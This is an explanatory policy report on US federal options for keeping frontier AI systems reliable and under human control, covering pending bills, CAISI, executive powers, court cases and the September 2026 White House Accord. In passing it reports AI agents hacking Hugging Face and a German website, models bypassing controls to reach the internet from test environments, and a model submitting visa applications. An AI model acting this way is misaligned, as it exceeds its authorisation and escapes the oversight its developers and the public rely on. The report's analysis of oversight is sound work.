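# Keeping powerful AI systems reliable and under human control: what US federal policy can require of developers

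## What a federal requirement is, and where US policy stands

A federal requirement is a duty that the United States government places on a company and can enforce. It might require the companies that build the most capable AI models to test a model before release, report accidents, admit outside auditors, or keep a working way to shut the model down. As of 6 December 2026, no federal statute imposes such a duty on them. Six companies have signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and the government runs a voluntary review of new models. California and New York have binding laws, and members of Congress have made three serious proposals.

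The administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence," so its Super Intelligence Force, the task force that follows up on the accord, deals with ordinary chatbots as well as any system smarter than a person. Members of Congress still use the clearer term "AI" in their bills.

### Basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Because that standard keeps changing, a law has to define the term by something measurable, such as the computing power used in training or the size of the company. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares a federal draft of June 2026 with the laws of California and New York. Under the federal draft, a company counted as a "frontier developer" only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, while the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers. A new company with a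 very capable model but little revenue could therefore fall outside the federal draft and still have duties under state law.

A *developer* is the company that trains the model, and a *deployer* is whoever puts it to use, such as a bank, a hospital or, often, the developer itself. The federal proposals concentrate on developers, which makes sense because a hospital that finds a dangerous fault in a model can stop using it but usually cannot retrain it.

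*Reliability* is how consistently a system does its intended job under stated conditions without also doing something harmful. *Human control* is the ability of authorised people to understand, limit, correct and stop a system in practice. The definition includes "in practice" because a shutdown button gives people very little control if nobody dares to press it.

An AI system can easily be reliable without being under human control, or the reverse, though people tend to confuse the two. Suppose an AI system balances supply and demand on a regional power grid. It has run for three years with hardly an error, and the utility has let go of the staff who used to do the work by hand. The system is reliable, but it is hard to stop because an operator who switches it off has nothing to put in its place. Now suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about doses. One employee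 can take it offline in a second, but it gets one answer in fifty wrong. At 10,000 questions a day, it gives 200 wrong answers daily until somebody notices the problem and switches it off.

A law can easily cover one of these cases and miss the other. The FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three proposals in Congress, is an example. The July text, which the office of Rep. Lori Trahan published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain listed kinds. The pharmacy's customers would be harmed one at a time, so their injuries would not meet this definition, however many there were. But the bill does address failures of control. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the incidents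 that count as critical, along with some cases in which a model deceives its developer in order to subvert controls.

Such failures have already happened. *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, September 2026) describes two cases involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. One swarm of agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Another had broken into a German website in May and turned it into a message board for the agents. OpenAI officials had known about the German case for weeks and kept it quiet, according to a Reuters report that Irwin quotes. This case poses the harder problem for legislators, because even a government with full power to order a shutdown could not have used that power without knowing about the break-in.

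### Five instruments, from a pledge to a statute

Federal officials can try to change what developers do in five main ways, and the legal force of these differs enormously.

The mildest federal approach is to convene companies and ask for a pledge. A pledge binds only those who sign, mostly through their reputations, and any signatory can walk away. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is a pledge of this kind. The White House put the accord's task force under Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, as Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*. The task force has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. A company that misses the deadline will have broken a promise, but no statute sets a penalty for that, even though the deadline makes the pledge look like a rule.

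A purchasing condition is more binding. The government is a large customer and can write safety terms into its contracts, which courts will enforce. The terms bind only companies that choose to sell to it, and only while the contract runs. On money alone, a developer that makes $60 million a year in profit from federal customers will accept a condition that costs it $40 million and give up the business if the condition costs $100 million. A new administration can also drop the terms from future contracts without asking Congress.

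An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it reaches private companies only where a statute already gives the president or an agency power over them. For example, the order President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, to issue "Binding Operational Directives" to protect the government's own systems, while a new clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity depends on voluntary collaboration with industry, according to Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026). The next president can cancel an order with a signature, and President Biden's main order on AI, Executive Order 14110, lasted less than fifteen months.

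An agency rule can bind companies without their agreement. The agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers them and issues a final text that has the force of law. An agency can use only the powers that Congress has given it, and courts strike down rules that go further. Undoing a rule normally means repeating this procedure, with reasons that will survive a lawsuit. The July FRONTIER Act would work largely through agency rules. It would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to carry out each of three rulemakings, including one on the minimum contents of developers' safety frameworks, which are their written plans for handling severe risks.

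A statute takes precedence over all of these. Both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or two-thirds of each house override a veto. It binds whomever it names, including later presidents, until Congress repeals it or a court finds it unconstitutional. But a president who dislikes a statute can enforce it weakly, and Congress can underfund the office responsible for it, so a statute is somewhat less permanent in practice than on paper.

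This ranking describes legal force, but practical force has recently differed from it. In June 2026 the administration applied export controls, which are meant to keep sensitive technology from foreign buyers, to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the outcome a de facto licensing system, "voluntary" in name only, which the president built without explicit authority from Congress. That is a critic's description, but it is hard to dismiss, because a developer that remembers June will treat a request from the Commerce Department as close to an order. Yet the developer has no public text that sets out what would satisfy the department, and a court would have little to measure the department's conduct against.

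### How policy got here

Policy has reversed direction more than once. In 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models and governments gathered for a summit on AI safety. Later the federal government, worried about slowing the industry, opposed state attempts to regulate frontier models. Attitudes shifted again in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new model Mythos had exceptional hacking abilities.

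- **July 2023:** Seven AI companies give the Biden White House voluntary safety commitments.
- **October 2023:** President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI.
- **January 2025:** President Trump revokes it on his first day back in office.
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- **September 2025:** California enacts SB 53, its law on frontier developers.
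- **December 2025:** President Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signs the order on voluntary reviews of frontier models.
- **July 2026:** Six House members introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- **29 September 2026:** Six companies sign the Accord.
- **3 December 2026:** Sen. Adam Schiff introduces the MONITOR Act.

### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the Commerce Department office that tests AI models and works on standards for them. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of scientists and engineers whose standards are mostly voluntary. Nearly anyone drafting a federal plan for frontier AI has to decide what to do with CAISI, because few other government offices have staff who know how to test a frontier model.

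Its legal basis is weak. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes it as an entity that Secretary Lutnick created without a statute. A later secretary could therefore reorganise or close it.

CAISI can test a model that a developer agrees to hand over. It can also test, without permission, a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. It can publish results and write guidelines, but it has no power of its own to demand access to a closed model or a company's records, to fine anyone, or to hold back a release. A developer may still hesitate to refuse a test or a request for records, because the Commerce Department also administers export controls.

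Several texts in Congress would establish the centre in law, but they differ on what it should become. A House Science Committee (2026) text from June would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to establish it under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The larger bill from which FRONTIER came would also have formally established CAISI and had it write voluntary guidelines and standards, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. In July, FRONTIER instead assigned the regulatory work to the new Under Secretary. An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, objects that the bill contains no section establishing that office, no authorisation of funds and no hiring authority, so someone would have to build a regulator from nothing while the 180-day deadlines were running. The objection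 seems right to me as a point about drafting, and the omissions seem easy to fix.

### The three proposals

FRONTIER began as part of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page text on 4 June 2026 as a discussion draft, which sponsors publish for comment before introducing a bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that it would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had looked for months for a Democrat willing to accept such a clause, and Trahan gave the Mythos announcement as a reason for joining.

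The two sponsors and four colleagues reworked the frontier-model provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, describes a single national standard with duties that increase with the developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by the legislation tracker BillTrack50.

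In November Trahan released a revision that differs on the point Obernolte had fought for. Federal law would now set a minimum, and states could impose stricter requirements. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision. Anyone who cites "the FRONTIER Act" needs to give the version, because the July bill and the November text treat state law in opposite ways.

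In September, Schiff, a California Democrat, had argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that independent monitors should work inside AI companies and that only legislation could make every company accept them. His MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes from Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft in early December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the outline as a minimum for the states to build on.

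| Proposal | Sponsors | Date | Status on 6 December 2026 | Basic design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | July bill: Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others. Revision: Trahan | 23 July 2026; revised 19 November | July bill introduced as H.R. 9925 and sent to two House committees; revision released | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside verification; no binding federal safety standards in the revision |
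| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | 3 December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate | Licensing: approval before release, with independent verification organizations |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer (D), Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) | Outline 19 November 2026; draft early December | Discussion draft, not introduced | Government evaluators inside companies, binding standards, power to block release |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, find that the current versions of the bills share three elements, which are a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and a government power to block dangerous models. They rate SAFE the strongest, partly because it would let CAISI require meaningful human oversight and limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities. Their main complaint is that most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the power to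 issue emergency halt orders would start almost at once. A law signed in March 2027 would therefore not take full effect until September 2028.

The designs also differ in what happens when the regulator does nothing. If an overworked office doesn't act on a model, the model stays off the market under MONITOR's licensing but can be released where the government has only a power to block. People will differ on which outcome is worse depending on how dangerous they think the next model is, and the sponsors plainly disagree about that danger.

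None of the three is likely to pass in its present form this year. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House. In the Senate, where ending debate on most bills takes 60 votes, they would need up to four Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, an override with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need as many as 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

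Some Republicans may vote for a narrow measure. Hashim and Irwin reported that Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in October that he supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Rivalry between committees could slow legislation under either party. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925 went to both Guthrie's committee and the Science Committee. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming Democratic committee leaders have lobbied against a single select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

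## Finding the legal power to require anything

A president has no general power to tell companies how to build their products. In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills to avert a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because no statute authorised the seizure. The same limit applies to AI, so a president who wants to impose requirements on developers has to rely on statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

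Under those acts, the executive branch can demand information from developers, restrict foreigners' access to a model, set terms for what the government buys, and pursue companies that deceive their customers. None of the acts clearly lets it make every developer test a model before release, meet a reliability standard, or keep a working off switch. Congress has to pass a new law to give it that power.

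### Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was the main attempt to use an old statute to get safety information from developers. Its legal basis for requiring reports was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, pay for extra production and demand information from industry.

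The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". It defined this as a large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. This 2023 federal definition already covered loss of control, because one of its three examples of such tasks was evading human control through deception. The other two were powerful hacking and helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction.

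Companies had to report their training plans, who held their models' weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Until the government issued guidance on those tests, companies had to include the results of any they had done related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities or a model's ability to copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report where the clusters were and how powerful they were.

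Until Commerce chose its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. (The section on coverage discusses whether computing power is a good measure.) A cluster that just met the order's threshold for clusters could perform 10^20 operations a second, so it would reach 10^26 in about 11.6 days at full theoretical speed, or 29 days at a more realistic 40% of that speed.

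The order required a developer to hand over the results of its tests, but it did not require the developer to run any, and no result barred a release. Suppose one company tested its model carefully and found that it could copy itself to other servers, while a rival never checked. Only the first company would have had an alarming result to report, and both could have released their models the next day.

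This weakness comes largely from the statute. Section 705 of the Act grants a power to collect information, which is a poor basis for telling a company what its product must do. The government can obtain information by regulation, subpoena or required report, and anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, though the prison term would presumably matter more to its executives.

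In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reports routine. Each quarter, a company would have told the bureau whether it had crossed the thresholds or planned to within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The rule never became final, and President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025.

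The revocation cancelled the president's instruction to Commerce but did not change the statute, so a later president could give the same instruction again if the Act is still in force. Most of the Act's powers, including the one in section 705, lapse unless Congress renews them, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. The administration was still using the Act a year after that date. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries on 8 October, and Jeyaretnam (2026), in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, reported another use two weeks later. Both uses concern production rather than reporting. The closest evidence of the government using the Act to collect information is a survey of about 500 manufacturers by the Pentagon and the Bureau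 of Industry and Security, which Newsroom America lists under the Act. The government evidently treats the Act as still in force, but anyone who plans to base a lasting reporting system on it should first read the termination clause, section 717, because a lapse would end the duty to report without a vote.

Grabow (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention by widening the meaning of "national defense". He objects mainly to subsidies, but his argument also applies to the 2023 order, which tied its reports to the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI". No court ruled on that link before the order was revoked. The link seems defensible for a model that the military uses or that can attack power grids, but rather strained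 for a model whose main fault is bad medical advice.

### Export controls and emergency powers

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreign national inside the United States. The June 2026 controls on Anthropic worked through the provision on sharing with foreign nationals. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the decision as a ban only on foreign nationals' access to the Fable 5 model, but a company that serves the public online can't easily tell which of its users are foreign.

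Commerce could use licences more deliberately than it did in June. It could allow foreign access only after a developer had fixed a known vulnerability, or had shown that it could cut off a misused account within minutes. Few developers would give up the foreign market to avoid such a condition. But the power covers only foreign access. If only Americans use a model, including the developer's own American staff, there is no export to license, however unreliable the model is. The rules also generally don't cover published technology, so they are a weak tool against a model whose weights are already free to download.

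Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual procedures for making rules and challenging them in court. This lets the government act quickly when a model turns out to be dangerous, but a developer may get no hearing. Bullock leaves open whether the June decision was wise, but objects that the government had to improvise with legally doubtful powers and gave the company no due process. He concludes that Congress should legislate, and it's hard to see how the executive branch could fix the problem by itself.

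The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 also applies only to matters with a foreign connection. The president must first declare a national emergency over a threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and can then regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Executive Order 14110 relied on this act to have Commerce propose rules requiring cloud companies to identify any foreign customer who trained a large model that might be useful for malicious hacking, and to report the training run. The rules would not have covered American developers that train models on their own machines for American customers, as much of the frontier industry does. Congress has also barred the president from using the act to restrict "informational materials", and a developer would argue that this includes a chatbot's answers.

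### Deceptive claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against purely domestic conduct. Section 5 of the FTC Act lets it pursue a company for a statement likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. In 2024 it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the product's work matched a human lawyer's. The company settled for $193,000.

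The same approach would work for claims about human control. Suppose a developer advertises that its staff can halt any of its AI agents within a minute, but in 30 of its last 100 drills they needed more than ten minutes. The FTC could seek an order that forbids the claim and requires evidence for similar claims in future. It could not pursue a rival for deception if the rival's agents took an hour to stop but the rival had made no claim about stopping them. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid such claims unless another law requires them to make statements about safety. California's SB 53 partly does this by requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which the FTC can compare with what the companies do. The FTC would still have to show that the statements mattered to customers, few of whom read a safety framework before subscribing to a chatbot.

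The FTC can also act against an "unfair" practice even where nobody has lied, if the practice causes substantial injury that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. This could cover a chatbot that repeatedly harms its users, but it is much less suited to a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. Section 6(b) is more useful for oversight because it lets the commission order companies to answer detailed questions even when it suspects no offence. The commission did this in September 2025 with seven companies whose chatbots act as companions. It could use a similar order to ask every frontier developer how it tests its shutdown procedures, but the order would not require developers to improve those procedures.

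### Purchasing conditions and the Anthropic dispute

As a customer, the government can ask for nearly anything related to the product, such as a maximum error rate, logs of what an AI agent did, or a way for operators to override the agent. In April 2025 the White House budget office told civilian agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and to keep suitable human oversight. Those instructions bound the agencies, which could then put matching terms in their contracts.

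The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, shows how much pressure the government can bring to a contract negotiation. In July 2025 the department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it demanded a clause letting it use Anthropic's Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

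The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes.

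Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the consequences of a mistake, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Its restrictions were only promises in a contract, since the company could neither see how the department used Claude nor technically prevent a particular use.

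The government argued that a military cannot let a supplier hold a veto over lawful operations. Its lawyer told the appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes the same case for the America First Policy Institute and adds that a company remains free to criticise the government and decline its business. A commander who has planned an operation around a model could reasonably worry about such a veto. That worry is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call the first supplier a danger to the whole supply chain.

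The courts have split. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and misapplied the first statute, section 3252 of title 10. She struck down the designation made under it and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that defence contractors stop all business with the company. On 25 September a D.C. Circuit appeals panel upheld the designation under the second statute by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the retaliation claim and found the department's decision reasonable.

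Part of the difference lies in the wording. Section 3252 covers sabotage or manipulation by "an adversary", while the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers acts by "any person". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a trade group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority saw no need for hostile intent. The majority thought that to "manipulate" a system could simply mean to control it skilfully. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. Her reading fits the law better, because the law lists manipulation beside sabotage and malicious code. Under the majority's reading, an openly negotiated licence term could count as a security threat.

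On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably take the case. For now, only one of the two designations stands.

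Judge Lin and the appeals court agree that the department may choose its own suppliers, which is the most important point for a drafter. The department could therefore refuse any model that lacks an override or a good enough test record. In this case, it used its buying power to remove limits that a developer had defended on grounds of reliability. The majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. A general can see a defect in a shutdown mechanism that a safety regulator would demand, and a purchasing condition has to specify who controls that mechanism.

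Purchasing power also has limits. Several federal appeals courts refused to let President Biden use the government's general purchasing statute to require vaccination of contractors' employees, because the requirement had so little to do with what the government was buying. In the Anthropic litigation, the Justice Department conceded that the section 3252 designation would not stop defence contractors from using Claude for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. So it is legally safe for the Pentagon to set conditions on the AI it buys, but a condition on everything a developer sells would need a statute.

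### What the courts would do with a binding rule

Suppose the government wants to require every frontier developer to file a safety report describing a model's risks and how the company manages them, and to let a government office test the model before release. Four bodies of law would matter, and which of the two duties is easier to impose depends on the law in question.

Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using an old clause of the Clean Air Act to shift the country's electricity away from coal. Requiring reports from fifteen companies is a much smaller step, and the Defense Production Act expressly mentions reports. Requiring developers to pass a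 test before releasing an AI system would give an agency control over the sale of some of the country's most valuable products. No existing statute clearly grants that power, so a court would very likely strike the requirement down.

The end of *Chevron deference* also makes it riskier for an agency to rely on an unclear statute. For forty years judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of such a statute. In *Loper Bright* (2024) the Supreme Court told them to find the best reading themselves, though Congress may still give an agency discretion, for instance by letting it set "reasonable" standards. Most judges would easily interpret the word "report", but they could disagree for years over whether a power to collect test results includes a power to order tests, choose them and decide what counts as a pass.

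Bullock found such a gap even in a new bill, the June draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have let CAISI penalise a developer for failing to hire an auditor, but did not make clear what would happen if the auditor found the developer's safeguards inadequate. CAISI might have filled the gap with a rule, but Bullock thought courts had grown too sceptical of broad agency readings for anyone to count on that. Both objections largely disappear if Congress writes the duty, the agency's discretion and the consequence of failure into the law.

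The First Amendment is different because Congress cannot legislate it away, and the duty to report is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge than the other duty. The government may generally make a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a rule that goes back to *Zauderer* (1985). Opinions get much stronger protection. In 2024 the federal appeals court for California ruled that the state probably could not make online companies write assessments of the risk that children would see harmful material, even though the assessments would stay confidential. A developer forced to write an essay on catastrophic risk would compare it to those assessments. It would have far more trouble objecting to a requirement to report how many times testers got past a safeguard, and in how many attempts.

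Running a test is mostly conduct, so a duty to test raises less of a First Amendment problem than a rule that also makes the developer wait for approval. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and a company could argue that the wait is a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which courts rarely allow. The government would answer that it is regulating what a product can do, such as break into a bank's computers, and not the ideas in its answers. That argument seems stronger for an agent that takes actions than for a chatbot, but no court has settled the question for frontier models.

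*Trade secrets* are the easiest problem to solve by careful drafting. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that they count as property, so the government may have to pay if it discloses a secret it had promised to keep. A company that submits data knowing that the law allows disclosure has a much weaker claim to compensation. Federal employees who disclose trade secrets without authority also commit a crime. A confidential report fits within these rules, and a public version can leave out training methods and security details. Testing creates a greater practical risk of theft, because someone who copies a model's weights has the whole product. Government testers can reduce that risk by working through a controlled connection or on the developer's premises, so that the weights stay with the developer.

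Without a new statute, a reporting requirement is far easier to defend in court than a testing requirement, because the government already has the power to ask for information but has none to hold back a release. A clear statute would narrow that gap, and a plain duty to test may be safer than a duty to report on free speech grounds. A drafter who wants both could require a specified set of tests and have the developer file the measured results in confidence, without requiring the company's own predictions about catastrophe. If a court later struck down the approval step, a severability clause covering each duty would let the testing and reporting continue.

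## Bringing companies together: what voluntary commitments achieve

A president can ask developers to adopt a safeguard even without the power to order it. The method has hardly changed since 2023. White House officials agree on a short text with the largest developers, executives come to Washington to sign it, and officials then ask about progress from time to time. No statute is needed because companies are free to refuse.

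Companies have good reasons to sign voluntary pledges. A pledge helps them argue in Congress that a stricter law is unnecessary. It also gets their rivals to promise the same thing in public, which matters to a developer that would like to spend more on safety but fears falling behind. Refusing may also be risky. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the latest pledge four days after an appeals court upheld one of the government's designations of his company as a supply chain risk. Nobody has shown that the ruling influenced him, but an executive in his position would think hard before refusing.

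After signing, a company that breaks its commitments risks bad press, angry staff and, in some cases, legal trouble. If it announces that an outside auditor has approved its controls when the auditor has barely started, the FTC could treat the announcement as a deceptive claim, and shareholders who relied on it could sue. A precise pledge can therefore have some indirect legal force, but a general statement that the company takes safety seriously would give the FTC or shareholders little basis for a case.

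### The Accord of 29 September 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed a summer of reported AI security incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

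The six signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists under its parent company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although both joined the first White House pledge in 2023 and train their own models. No foreign developer signed either, so the Accord does not cover the Chinese models that anyone in the United States can download.

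The text fills about a page and asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control.

The first layer is internal controls. Companies should monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as their developers intend (alignment), both in training and in use. This monitoring should cover risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons. Companies should also prevent their models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways. Leading developers already had controls like these (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*), but they did not always work. The model behind the Hugging Face breach had bypassed a mechanism that OpenAI built to keep it off the web. A commitment to have controls therefore achieves little unless someone checks whether they work.

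The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and whether the company fixes the problems it finds. Executives can overrule such a team even when it is right. On the day of the signing, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

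Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls are working. The Accord names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), and each company hires its own. (The section on outside auditors explains how such an audit works and what keeps it honest.)

The last layer is an independent committee of the company's board. It should receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure the company fixes what they find. This is the best answer in the Accord to ignored warnings, because a worried engineer or auditor can go to someone above the chief executive. How much it helps depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes, so he could soon replace committee members who defied him over a release.

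None of the four layers includes a promise that staff will be able to stop a model that misbehaves. A company could monitor its agents closely, have the monitoring audited every year, and still need six hours to shut the agents down.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards. They wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but that they were committing to them regardless. President Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both men could support the Accord because it leaves open whether a law should follow. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that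 the country is keeping a self-regulatory framework for now.

### The task force and its deadlines

Someone has to follow up on a pledge. On 4 October, five days after the signing, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Department of War, and two other Trump appointees, Scott Kupor and Andrew Ferguson.

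According to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications. The incident prompted the task force, which had not yet formally met, to tell AI companies to report and immediately correct any rogue behaviour. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called this a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The task force's leaders warned that they would not tolerate late notice, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". It is unclear what they would do to a company that was slow to comply, since the task force has no statutory power to fine anyone.

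At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to write a report on risk. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability", as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The last topic is the closest to human control. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

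*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system could be the most useful thing the task force produces, because officials often learn of incidents late. But if reporting is voluntary, the system would probably have missed the break-in at the German website, since a company that hides an incident from the public can also hide it from the government.

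For its first two months, the Accord had no dates. Officials and the six companies agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety
- hire an external auditor
- announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls.

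By 31 January 2027, each is to:

- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place
- "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

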